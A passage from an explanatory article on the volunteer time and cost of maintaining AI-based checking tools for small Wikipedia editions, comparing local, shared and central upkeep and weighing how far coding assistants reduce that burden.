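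Kranen calls these models relatively modest, so a maintainer who moves to Lift Wing to save money should first run the benchmark to check that the models are good enough for the job.

### What a small edition can manage

For many languages, Wikipedia is the only major reference work. Small editions may have the most to gain from tools that save volunteers' time, but they have fewer to choose from because, as Bjork-James notes, generative AI doesn't work in every language. Tools are also harder to afford in some places. Kranen points out that a $20 subscription to a coding assistant costs about two days' wages in Pakistan.

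A few editors can translate a tool's messages, adjust a prompt or threshold on a wiki page, collect examples of mistakes and switch the tool off, but they probably can't spare 420 hours a year.

They wouldn't need that many. An edition with 1% of English Wikipedia's volume would have about 400 checks a month and, at the rates in the budget, less than one complaint. Replacing models, fetching sources and managing keys take 192 of the other 280 hours, and most of that work is the same in every language. The remaining 88 hours go to the benchmark and its labels, which need people who read the language. The table shows how this would work for ten small editions.

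| Arrangement | Who does the 192 hours of common work | Hours for each edition |
|---|---|---|
| Local copies | Each edition separately | 280 |
| Shared upkeep | The ten editions together | 107 |
| Central upkeep | Foundation staff | 88 |

Local copies give an edition the most control, but they take the most work to maintain, and a repair to one copy doesn't reach the others. Central upkeep needs the fewest volunteer hours, but the Foundation can change its priorities, as it did with Community Tech's tools, or decide that one shared model is enough for everyone, as it did after ORES.

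Shared upkeep needs only about 19 hours more per edition than central upkeep, although the table leaves out the time ten communities would spend reaching agreement. Shared upkeep looks like the best choice if the Foundation hosts the model and at least two people can repair the code. If all ten editions rely on one programmer, they are no safer than the users of Fastily's tools.

Mitchsavl and colleagues report that the Foundation's editing team is developing a way for volunteers to write their own checks as user scripts that run inside VisualEditor. This could make sharing easier. One check might warn writers about very long sentences. Staff would maintain the editing screen and the connection to it, and each community would maintain its own check.

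Even 88 hours is too much for the smallest editions. On Pali Wikipedia, one careful person could read a year's usable edits in an afternoon, so an edition like that is probably better off without an AI checker.

### Whether AI assistance solves the problem

Coding assistants help with some of this work, as they did with Depictor's upgrade. But Kranen had written the program himself and codes for a living, so he could tell whether the new version worked. He also asks how people with little experience are supposed to judge code a model has written for them.

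A chatbot can also help a beginner with hosting. When the volunteer rtnf moved some small web tools to Toolforge, they had to create an account for the tool, set up a code repository, adjust configuration files and log in to a remote server. Steps like these stop many people who have a good idea for a tool. rtnf managed by adapting an existing example, but a chatbot could have explained each step.

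Writing new code is now so cheap that its price is a poor guide to what a tool will cost. Kranen estimates that an inexpensive model could generate roughly 3 million lines of code for about $11, as much as MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia, and all its extensions contain. Somebody would still have to understand that code when it broke. Willison (2026) quotes the programmer Florian Herrengt on how this can end up, with a team asking an AI to fix the same bug for the fourth time and nobody on the team able to say where the data comes from.

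Existing maintainers pay for cheap code too. Kranen describes volunteers who spend their limited time reviewing careless AI-written changes to their projects.

Kim's study suggests that writing the repairs seldom caused the delay. At least 43% of the changes carried a label showing that an AI assistant had helped to write them, and most changes still came after the shutdown. An assistant can write six lines in seconds, but somebody has to know that the model is about to be shut down. Kim recommends using a program to check for this by comparing the model names in a tool's code with the companies' lists of shutdown dates.

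In the budget, replacing models and repairing source fetching take 144 of the 420 hours. If an assistant halved that time, the total would fall to 348 hours. It could also draft replies to complaints, but an editor who thinks a flag is wrong will usually want an answer from someone who can change the tool.

Kranen credits Netha Hussain, another Wikimedian, with the distinction between building a tool with AI and putting a model inside it. Depictor's upgrade used AI only to build the tool, so it didn't leave Kranen with a model to replace or a bill for every use. Editors who want to try a coding assistant could start with an old tool that people still use, as long as someone who understands it is willing to check the result.
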